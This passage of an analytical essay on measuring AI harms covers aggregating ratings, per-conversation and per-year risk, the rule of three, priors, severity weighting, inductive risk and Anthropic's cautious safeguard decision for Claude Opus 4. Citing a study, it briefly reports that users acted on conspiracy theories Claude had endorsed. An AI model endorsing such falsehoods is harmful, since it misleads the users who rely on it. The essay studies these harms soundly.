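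The results of the first two rules depend on whom the company recruits. With only one wheelchair user among the ten, the average would be 18 and the company would show the joke. With six, a majority would block it. The third rule gives the same result for any mix of these raters that includes a wheelchair user, but somebody has to decide which group is most affected. That is easy here, but it would be harder with a joke about a strict religious upbringing, which might hurt believers and comfort people who had left the faith.

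### Whether to keep the disagreement

Many AI researchers now argue that developers should keep the individual ratings instead of reducing them to one label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that majority voting typically favours a Western, White, male perspective. In the wheelchair example, a majority label of "safe" would not show that every wheelchair user objected. A regulator who wanted to apply a different rule later would need the ten ratings, because nobody can recover them from the label.

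*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* argues that a single label presents a value judgement as a fact and makes models overconfident about the cases where people disagree most. Its evidence comes from one set of posts, and it offers the wider claim as a hypothesis.

A rule has to produce one answer. A chatbot must either reply or refuse, and a reporting law must specify which incidents count. The separate ratings can be combined to reach that answer and still be kept. For example, a company can store all ten scores for the joke and still block it.

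*The Consensus Trap* describes a method called jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, for instance half wheelchair users, and a model predicts how that jury would judge the content. Choosing the jurors is still a value judgement, but other people can see it and object.

Personal settings would avoid the need for a single answer in some cases. Someone who dislikes dark humour could switch it off, and Li and colleagues' prediction test suggests that a model could learn such preferences from examples. Settings don't help when the harm falls on someone else, for example when a user wants a joke to send to a disabled colleague.

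A more serious objection is that some raters are wrong, and a system that treats every complaint as a difference in perspective will preserve their mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that content any group considers harmful gets flagged. That would protect the wheelchair users, but it could also flag many harmless replies. If ten groups each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, independently of one another, together they would flag about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), possibly including jokes that wheelchair users wanted to tell about themselves.

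It matters whether raters disagree because one of them made a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what raters believe the right label is from how consistently they express that belief. A company could check consistency by asking people to rate some items twice. A rater who scores the same joke 90 for harm on Monday and 10 on Friday, without having changed their mind, probably made a mistake. If the rater returns to 90 after rereading the instructions, their objection is harder to dismiss.

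When the question is about effects, a rater can be consistent but wrong. If a rater always says that a two-day fast is safe for people with diabetes, keeping that opinion in the data as a minority view would help nobody. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how subjective a task is before deciding how to handle disagreement. This is difficult for safety ratings because "Is this reply harmful?" is a question about both effects and values.

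A better form might ask separately what would probably happen to this user and how bad that would be. Doctors and follow-up studies could correct many of the answers to the first question. The company would still need a rule for combining answers to the second, and in the wheelchair example the choice of rule alone determines whether anyone sees the joke.

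## The probability and size of a harm

A reviewer's estimate that a chatbot has a one-in-ten-million chance of seriously injuring someone means little unless the reviewer says whether that chance is per conversation, per user or per year across all users. The size of the injury needs a separate estimate, and a regulator who has both estimates must still choose how to combine them.

### One in ten million of what

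Gasiola and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean at least three things. It could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case rain at some point is almost certain, or that it will definitely rain, but over only 40% of the region.

The probability of harm from AI depends on which event is being estimated. Suppose a chatbot has 2 billion conversations a year with 50 million users, and each conversation independently has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a serious injury. The expected number of injuries is 200 a year (2 billion ÷ 10 million). For a user who has the average 40 conversations a year, the chance that any of them causes a serious injury is about 1 in 250,000. The chance of at least one serious injury across all users that year is almost 100%.

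| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A particular conversation causes an injury | 1 in 10 million |
| An average user, with 40 conversations, suffers an injury during the year | About 1 in 250,000 |
| The chatbot injures at least one person during the year | Almost exactly 1 |

The chance of a year without any injuries is about e⁻²⁰⁰, a decimal with 86 zeros after the point. A health minister could therefore truthfully say that the chatbot is certain to injure people within a year, even though the developer could also be right to call the danger of a single conversation negligible.

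Even the figure for an average user could mislead. If all 200 injuries happened within a group of 50,000 people in crisis, each person in that group would have a 1 in 250 chance of injury, a thousand times the average.

The choice of which event to assess also affects how severe a harm looks. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. A regulator who assesses one post at a time will find little harm, but thousands of posts over several years could together cause an illness.

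The event to measure depends on the decision. Someone wondering whether to confide in a chatbot needs to know the chance of harm to a person like them, while a regulator concerned with public health needs to know the total harm each year. An outcome rule therefore has to specify the injury, the people and the period before anyone can check whether a system complies.

### What a run of harmless tests shows

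A developer who wants to know the chance of injury per conversation might run 100,000 test conversations and find no harm. This is evidence that the chance is low, but it doesn't show that the chance is zero.

If the true chance of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* harmless tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* that would make such a run only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without ever seeing a particular complication.

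If 100,000 tests produce no injuries, the upper limit on the injury rate is 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 2 billion conversations a year, that would be 60,000 injuries. The true number could be 200 or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 60,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million tests without an injury, and even then there could be 200 injuries a year.

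Testing the conversations in which harm is most likely could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose injuries occur only when a user is in crisis, and one conversation in 1,000 involves such a user. An overall rate of 1 in 10 million is then a rate of 1 in 10,000 among crisis conversations, so 30,000 harmless tests of crisis conversations would be enough.

Some tests already approach this size. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026), but these were spread across dozens of models. If 50 models had shared them equally, each would have had 1,000. By the rule of three, a danger that never appeared in one model's tests could still occur in up to 3 of every 1,000 such conversations. The rule isn't needed for more common failures, because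 testers can count them directly. For example, Transluce found most models too willing to help with farewell notes, and could count how often they did so.

The shortcut also depends on simulated crises resembling real ones. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, compared test results with 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Failure rates on suicide and self-harm were far higher in the tests. Part of the difference may be because the tests used Ash's model alone, while the real conversations also had a separate safety system.

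In the real conversations, the researchers found no user at risk of suicide who went without crisis resources. By the rule of three, the rate of such cases could still be as high as 1.5 per 10,000 conversations. They also found three conversations in which a user mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent and received no crisis resources. Those three are 0.015% of all the conversations but 0.38% of the ones that an AI judge had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. The second figure is about 25 times as high because it leaves out conversations that probably didn't involve either.

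The zero is weaker evidence than the rule of three assumes, because psychologists read only the conversations that the AI judge had flagged and the safety system had not. Any case that both missed would count as safe. Stamatis and colleagues describe their failure rate as a lower bound. The failures they counted were missing crisis resources, which may or may not lead to an injury. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker.

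### Five estimates from the same tests

Gasiola and colleagues contrast frequentist and Bayesian statistics. Frequentists treat probability as a frequency in the data, so they may estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred as zero. Few would settle for that estimate, since the rule of three, which puts an upper limit on that chance, is also a frequentist method. Bayesians start with a prior, a set of probabilities that expresses what people believed before the tests, and update it with the results.

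The table applies both approaches to the 100,000 harmless tests and 2 billion conversations a year. The first two Bayesian rows use standard priors meant to express no particular opinion. The last assumes that a very similar earlier chatbot caused 2 injuries in 10 million conversations.

| Method | Estimated rate per conversation | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the tests | 0 | 0 |
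| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Bayesian average, every rate equally likely beforehand | 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Bayesian average, Jeffreys prior | 1 in 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Bayesian average, prior based on the earlier chatbot | 2 in 10 million | 400 |

In the last row, the new tests lower the estimate by only about 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the old chatbot is a good guide to the new one, which is a question for engineers and clinicians, not arithmetic. The two supposedly neutral priors differ by a factor of two, and a regulator could not use the tests to choose between them.

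*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against always using the upper limit, as a cautious regulator might, because deliberately high figures can backfire in later calculations. It concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an old safeguard failed 100 times in 100,000 tests, a rate of 0.1%, while a new one has not failed in 1,000 tests, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. A regulator who compared 0.3% with 0.1% would keep the old safeguard, although nothing in the data suggests that it is better.

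*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a similar criticism and adds that the estimates become more pessimistic when analysts combine probabilities. If an accident requires three separate failures, multiplying the upper limits on their rates assumes that all three rates are as high as the test results allow, which is much less likely than one of them being that high.

These are good reasons not to treat the upper limit as a best estimate, but it still shows how little a short test can rule out. It also gives developers a reason to test more. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if developers are instead allowed to report an unobserved harm as zero, they do best by collecting little data.

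### Distress among users and harm to them

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, still cited the estimate in November 2026. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied it to the 900 million users claimed for ChatGPT at the time, which gives 1.35 million people a week. This assumes that the share stayed the same as the number of users grew.

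The event here is a user showing such signs within a week. Multiplying 1.35 million by 52 would not give the number of people per year, because it would count anyone who was in distress for months many times. OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures can't be combined to show how many such messages a distressed user sends, because the one for messages includes implicit signs and the one for users includes only explicit ones.

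Rare events are also hard to detect accurately. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,500 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 2,350 people, over 40% of them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag about 6,300 people in total. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but its post does not give the detector's error rates.

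Even a perfect detector would count users in distress, whether or not the chatbot had harmed them. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she had not revealed to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. OpenAI was trying to count the users who wrote explicitly about suicide in a given week, a group that would include both Rottenberg and a user who wrote similar messages and whom the chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

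OpenAI's figure for distress doesn't show how often the chatbot made matters worse, which a researcher would need to know to estimate harm. The chatbot would harm 1,350 people a week if it made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.35 million, but only 13 or 14 if it did so for one in 100,000.

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not fit their own values (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user believes or does afterwards. In some transcripts,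 though, users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or regretted sending messages that it had written for them.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people about a user. Delusions appeared in 55% of them and suicidal thoughts in 6%. Like other incident reports, these don't include the total number of users, so they can't be used to calculate how likely a harm is. The percentages also depend on who reports. Loss of insight, meaning that people no longer recognise that they are ill, appeared in 60% of the second-hand reports but only 22% of the first-hand ones, perhaps because people who have lost insight rarely report their own case.

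The reports are better evidence of severity than of probability. In the 84 that stated how long the symptoms lasted, the median duration was four months. A regulator could combine this information with a probability from another source, but neither the reports nor the counts of distressed users show how many people became ill because of the chatbot.

### Randomness and ignorance

The result of throwing a fair die is uncertain only because the throw is random. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and studying the die won't reduce it. If somebody may have loaded the die, the result is also uncertain because we don't know how the die is weighted. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred throws would remove most of it.

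Both randomness and ignorance make the harms of AI uncertain. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so even someone who knew its exact failure rate could not predict which conversation would go wrong. Usually nobody knows that rate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, regard ignorance as the main problem with advanced AI. There is little historical data, and outside researchers often lack access to the models. Even developers have no complete description of how a model works, because training produces its inner workings automatically.

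In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Howell (2024) argues that risk management cannot prevent some of the harms of generative AI. Risk management depends on knowing the possible outcomes, but generative AI adapts continually and enters social systems that nobody fully understands, so some harms will be impossible to foresee. Howell would prefer rules for particular uses, along with insurance and other ways of compensating for harm after it happens.

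This objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. Chatbots have billions of conversations, and researchers can count wrong voting deadlines or missing crisis messages just as insurers count car accidents. No such record exists for an AI system that helps someone build a new kind of weapon. If nobody has imagined a harm, an analyst cannot even name the event whose probability needs estimating.

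Nuclear engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never occurred. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees and event trees to divide accidents into smaller failures. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from a first failure through the success or failure of each safeguard. The analysts gave each step a probability and combined these probabilities to estimate the chance of an accident.

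*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method suits AI poorly in its original form. The method assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system could fail. That is difficult for language models because they operate in open-ended settings, and their reasoning is opaque and can produce errors that look like correct answers. One adaptation of the method gives a range of risk instead of a single number and records the assumptions behind the range.

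Estimates of a harm's probability can span a very wide range. Suppose an AI-assisted attack needs three independent steps, and experts put the chance of each between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of the whole attack then lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. A regulator willing to accept a 1 in 100 chance could use this estimate, because the whole range falls below that limit, but a regulator with a limit of 1 in a million could not, because the chance might be above or below it.

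The steps may not be independent either. If 10% of attackers can complete the first step and 10% can complete the second, multiplying the two gives 1% who can do both. But if the same skilled people succeed at each step, 10% can do both. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for often overlooking such connections, and for assessing what a model can do without estimating how likely or how bad the harm would be.

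Howell's preferred remedy still requires some estimates. An insurer has to set a price, and without data it must guess, add a large margin for uncertainty or cap what it will pay. The first two require a judgement about probability, even if nobody publishes it. A cap protects the insurer but leaves victims with any loss above it.

Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries all combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Guarantees would answer the objection well because they don't depend on a reliable estimate. But Touzet and colleagues accept that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees. A regulator may therefore have neither a usable probability nor a guarantee for the most severe and least familiar harms, and Howell is right that a precise-looking number would be misleading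 in those cases.

### One certain death or a small chance of a million

The AI Act leaves open how to combine estimates of a harm's probability and severity, even when both are reliable. Gasiola and colleagues compare three methods. One is to calculate expected harm by multiplying severity by probability. A severity-first regulator sorts systems by how bad their effects could be, then estimates probabilities only for the worst. A probability-first regulator starts with the most likely harms.

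Suppose one system is certain to kill one person, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The expected harm is one death in each case. In the table, a regulator acts on any expected harm above half a death. The severity-first regulator first excludes any system that could not kill at least 100 people, and the probability-first regulator first excludes any system whose chance of killing anyone is below 1 in 1,000.

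| Rule | One certain death | One-in-a-million chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Act | Act |
| Severity first | Drop | Act |
| Probability first | Act | Drop |

The two filters give opposite results because a system screened out at the first step never reaches the second. A regulator who calculated the expected harm of every system would avoid this problem but would have to estimate every probability. Filtering by severity first reduces that work when many systems plainly cannot do much damage.

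A catastrophe that killed a million people at once would also destroy hospitals, food supplies and governments. Someone may reject expected harm as a measure for this reason, but the formula can count these losses as part of the catastrophe's severity. If the catastrophe is as bad as three million separate deaths, its expected harm is three times what the death count alone would give.

Uncertainty about the probability can also break the tie. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of the catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The average is about 5 in a million, so the expected harm is about five deaths, compared with one for the certain death. This happens even though one in a million, the chance that produced the tie, is midway between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

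Even after these corrections, people can reasonably care about the difference between two systems with the same expected number of deaths. The first system is certain to kill somebody, while the second will almost certainly kill nobody. Allowing 100,000 systems of the first kind would kill 100,000 people for certain. Allowing 100,000 independent gambles of the second kind would carry an almost 10% chance of at least one catastrophe and about a 90% chance of no deaths.

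Gasiola and colleagues worry about extreme harms with very low probabilities. If the chance of killing a million people were 1 in 10 million, the expected harm would be a tenth of a death, and the regulator in the table would do nothing. The table's severity-first approach would also miss this case, because the system would pass the first step and fail the second. The regulator would have to act on severity alone to catch it, which is difficult because almost any powerful technology could conceivably kill a million people.

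A regulator that screens risks by probability first can discard an unlikely catastrophe before anyone has asked how bad it would be. This approach is better than screening by severity first at catching common harms that are small for each person, such as a privacy loss for ten million users. A regulator that screens by severity first could catch those too by adding up everyone's losses before screening, which means treating the combined loss as the event.

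According to Gasiola and colleagues, the AI Act implicitly puts the severity of harm before its probability. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. Its list of high-risk uses includes only those that could have severe effects, and a listed system can then leave the high-risk class if harm is unlikely.

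The evidence is suggestive, but expected harm could also explain the ban on facial recognition. A camera that scans every passer-by almost always interferes with their privacy, so legislators might have considered the harm both serious and nearly certain.

Neither expected harm nor a rule that puts severity first explains the exceptions in the EU AI Act. The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but allows them for medical or security reasons, even though the intrusion on the employee may be just as great. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act also weighs the expected harm against the system's purpose, and then weighs how much regulation would reduce the harm against what it would cost companies and public bodies. They hold that only interference with the recognised core of a fundamental right outweighs a system's purpose in every case.

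### Ranking harms to rights

Deaths can be counted, but to compare a breach of privacy with an unfair trial, a regulator needs a common measure of severity. The usual candidate is money, which works reasonably well for harm to property. However, in its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

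Courts nevertheless put prices on some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, a case that Gasiola and colleagues cite, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The award compensated one claimant for one transfer. Multiplying it by ten million people gives €4 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of how bad it would be for a government to monitor everybody.

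An analyst can instead rank harms without pricing them. Gasiola and colleagues note that a court does this whenever it decides that one right outweighs another in a particular case. If courts repeatedly treat A as worse than B, and B as worse than C, an analyst can combine these rulings into a ranking. Scholars have also proposed scales, such as low, medium, high and very high, based on features like how grave an interference is and how long it lasts.

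Even ranking harms requires a way to judge each one, and the people affected are not always reliable judges. Sharma and colleagues found that users' ratings were more often thumbs-up for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions than for conversations in general. A user who approves of a message on the day Claude writes it may regret sending it a month later, so perceived severity depends partly on when someone asks.

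Court decisions are also an uncertain guide because courts rank particular interferences with rights, not rights in general. A judge who puts data protection above a company's freedom to do business is deciding about one use of data by one company. The same judge might decide the other way if the breach were minor and the remedy would ruin the company. A general ranking of rights would hide the facts that produced each decision.

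A regulator can rank harms by severity without giving them a monetary value, and that ranking may be enough for a rule that considers severity first. The regulator can choose a reference case, such as a hiring tool that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity, and examine every system whose possible effects rank at least as high.

Calculating expected harm requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another, not just which is worse. Suppose system A is certain to cause a medium harm and system B has a 40% chance of causing a very high one. If the four levels of the scale count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, medium is 2 and very high is 4, so A's expected harm is 2 and B's is 1.6, which makes A worse. If each level is instead twice as bad as the one before, the values are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A's expected harm is still 2, but B's is now 3.2, so B is worse even though the harms are ranked in the same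 order.

Economists can estimate how much worse one level of harm is than another, without putting a price on either, by asking people to choose between gambles. If a regulator considers a medium harm that is sure to happen as bad as a 25% chance of a very high one, then the very high harm counts as four times as bad. But this method assumes that the regulator weighs harms by their expected value. Someone who thinks that torture or a rigged trial is too grave to trade against lesser harms at any probability would refuse to choose, and would have to set a cut-off on severity instead.

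## Whether harm can be measured without value judgements

Defining harm and weighing one harm against another both take value judgements. Finding out how often an injury happens may also take them, even after a law has named the injury. The best-known argument for this view comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*.

### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner thought the usual arguments on this subject were weak. Scientists do choose which problems to study, and their feelings do affect their work. But a critic can reply that the choice comes before the science and that the feelings are a fault in it. Rudner's own argument concerns something scientists can't avoid:

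1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

It follows that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as citizens. For example, we would want very good evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

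A scientist could try to avoid the judgement by following a convention, such as the common rule of accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. A scientist who uses the same level for drugs and belt buckles treats mistakes about either as equally serious, which is also a value judgement.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists read the slides for the original study, again for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and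 again for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts who did the 1990 reading could not agree and settled cases by majority vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulation may then be too lax. Calling them all cancerous has the opposite effect. Hiding from pathologists which rats received dioxin would help if it spread the errors evenly. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

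### One test, two cut-offs

An invented example shows how the size of each error affects the choice. Suppose a regulator tests whether AI models can seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Dangerous models tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above a cut-off.

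A false alarm puts safeguards on a harmless model, which costs money and obstructs some legitimate biologists. A miss leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. In the last two rows of the table, each false alarm counts as 1.

| | Cut-off at 50 | Cut-off at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Total cost if a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm | 205 | 145 |
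| Total cost if a miss is 20 times as bad | 280 | 445 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 catches 15 more dangerous models and flags 135 more harmless ones. This is worth doing if missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one (135 ÷ 15), but the test scores don't show whether it is.

The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower cut-off. Two regulators who choose different cut-offs may therefore disagree about a fact, a value or both.

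Douglas points out that moving the cut-off on a given test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better test or a larger sample, which may be expensive. A two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denies that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide based on that probability and how serious a mistake would be in their own case.

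This works well in the weapons example. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards when the probability of danger is above 10%. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should add them above 1%. If the tester reports a probability of 5%, only the second person will add safeguards, even though both accept the tester's work.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that real science looks quite different, since physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving them a probability.

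Two standard and supposedly neutral priors can give estimates that differ by a factor of two, as in the example of the 100,000 harmless test conversations. Rudner's answer is therefore strong against anyone who reports a single number, but weaker against a tester who reports both estimates and explains the difference.

Douglas also objects that many of the choices never reach the person who decides. A minister who receives a cancer rate doesn't see how the pathologists classified each borderline slide. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but repairs it by generalising its assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results. For example, an adviser who can report a risk only as "low", "medium" or "high" has to round, and rounding a doubtful case down is riskier for the public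 than rounding it up.

### Hedged claims

Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) argues that scientists should keep their values out of their findings because elected institutions, not "a handful of experts", should set a society's goals. He agrees that a scientist who must give a definite answer under uncertainty has to decide which errors to risk, but denies that policy advice needs definite answers.

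The dioxin researchers could have given a range of tumour counts by classifying the borderline growths both ways, and repeated their calculations at several levels of statistical significance. Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of understanding. Authors give a full probability distribution only at the highest level, and at the lowest they may simply report that scientists understand a process poorly.

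In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas replies that somebody must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. Such claims could in theory be wrong, but nobody makes an ethical judgement before relying on them.

Betz is probably right that scientists can always find a claim weak enough to be safe, but a very weak claim may be of little help. A tester who reports that a chatbot causes somewhere between zero and 60,000 injuries a year is unlikely to be wrong, but a regulator could cite that range to support almost any decision. Betz also concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify and report every uncertainty. When they choose which ones to pursue, they are judging which errors matter most, as Douglas argues.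 Hedging can therefore move much, but perhaps not all, of the value judgement to the people who make the decision.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic relied on a hedged claim in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. The safeguards included software to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's testing, says that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but could not "clearly rule out" that it did.

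Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold for these protections as a model's ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Part of the evidence came from a trial described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, the internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The model therefore multiplied the score by 2.53, which was below the limit of 2.8.

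The model passed on those averages. But if the two scores were at opposite ends of their margins, the true multiple could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The result therefore can't establish whether the model was above or below the limit.

Anthropic decided the matter by applying its rule, which requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model with less protection. If the rule had instead required the stronger safeguards only for models shown to be dangerous, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its ordinary safeguards on the same evidence.

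Jared Kaplan of Anthropic defended the rule in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that when the company is unsure, "we want to bias towards caution". That is a judgement about which mistake is worse. Anthropic also made the decision because it had already planned to protect its next most advanced model early, to be prepared and start improving the safeguards.

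A cautious burden of proof is easier to justify when false alarms do little damage. Anthropic expected its blocking software to stop some legitimate requests, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. Each exemption reduces the disruption caused by safeguards on a model that turns out to be harmless.

Betz could point out that "we cannot rule it out" is a hedged claim, and that the value judgement lies in the rule. This is largely true of Opus 4. But Anthropic determined that a smaller model released at the same time, Claude Sonnet 4, needed only the ordinary safeguards. According to *Claude 4*, Sonnet 4 had multiplied the score by 1.70. Ruling out a danger means accepting a hypothesis, and a mistake would have left a dangerous model less protected. No experiment can show how far below a threshold counts as "sufficiently far".

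The trial also graded written plans rather than actual weapons. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, ask whether such evaluations measure the real danger. If they don't, a company that requires evidence of safety before relaxing its safeguards may have to keep them for a long time. For its later model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again chose to "treat the model as having" the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons, and kept the same level of protection.

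### Separating assessment from management

American regulators have long tried to separate facts from values by dividing the work. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that federal agencies distinguish clearly between risk assessment and risk management. Assessors estimate the risk by finding out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how many people are exposed. Managers then decide what to do about the risk, considering costs, politics and public values.

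The Council recognised that assessors often have to choose between assumptions when the evidence doesn't settle which is right, and that these choices can involve policy. It therefore wanted agencies to publish guidelines on which assumptions to use. It also advised against moving assessors into a separate organisation.

*The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), Douglas's doctoral dissertation, argues that the assessment of dioxin involved value judgements. The 1978 study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer, and found no significant increase at the lowest dose. Some scientists took this as evidence of a threshold below which dioxin is safe, while others thought the study was too small to show the effect. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States.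 Assessors had to decide whether to assume a threshold before any manager could weigh the costs.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. One team tests the model, another criticises the findings, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide which safeguards the model needs. But the testers examined several versions of each model from different points in training and deliberately chose to be conservative by reporting the highest scores that any version achieved. They made that choice before the managers saw the assessment.

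The distinction is still useful because a manager who wants a lenient rule should not be able to get one by asking for a lower estimate, and keeping the two tasks apart makes such pressure easier to notice. In the weapons example, assessors could report the number of misses and false alarms at every cut-off and leave the manager to judge how bad each error is. Even so, the assessors' figures would depend partly on value judgements. The Council's guidelines are a sensible response to this because they let people dispute an assumption before they know which product it will favour.

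### Which values may enter

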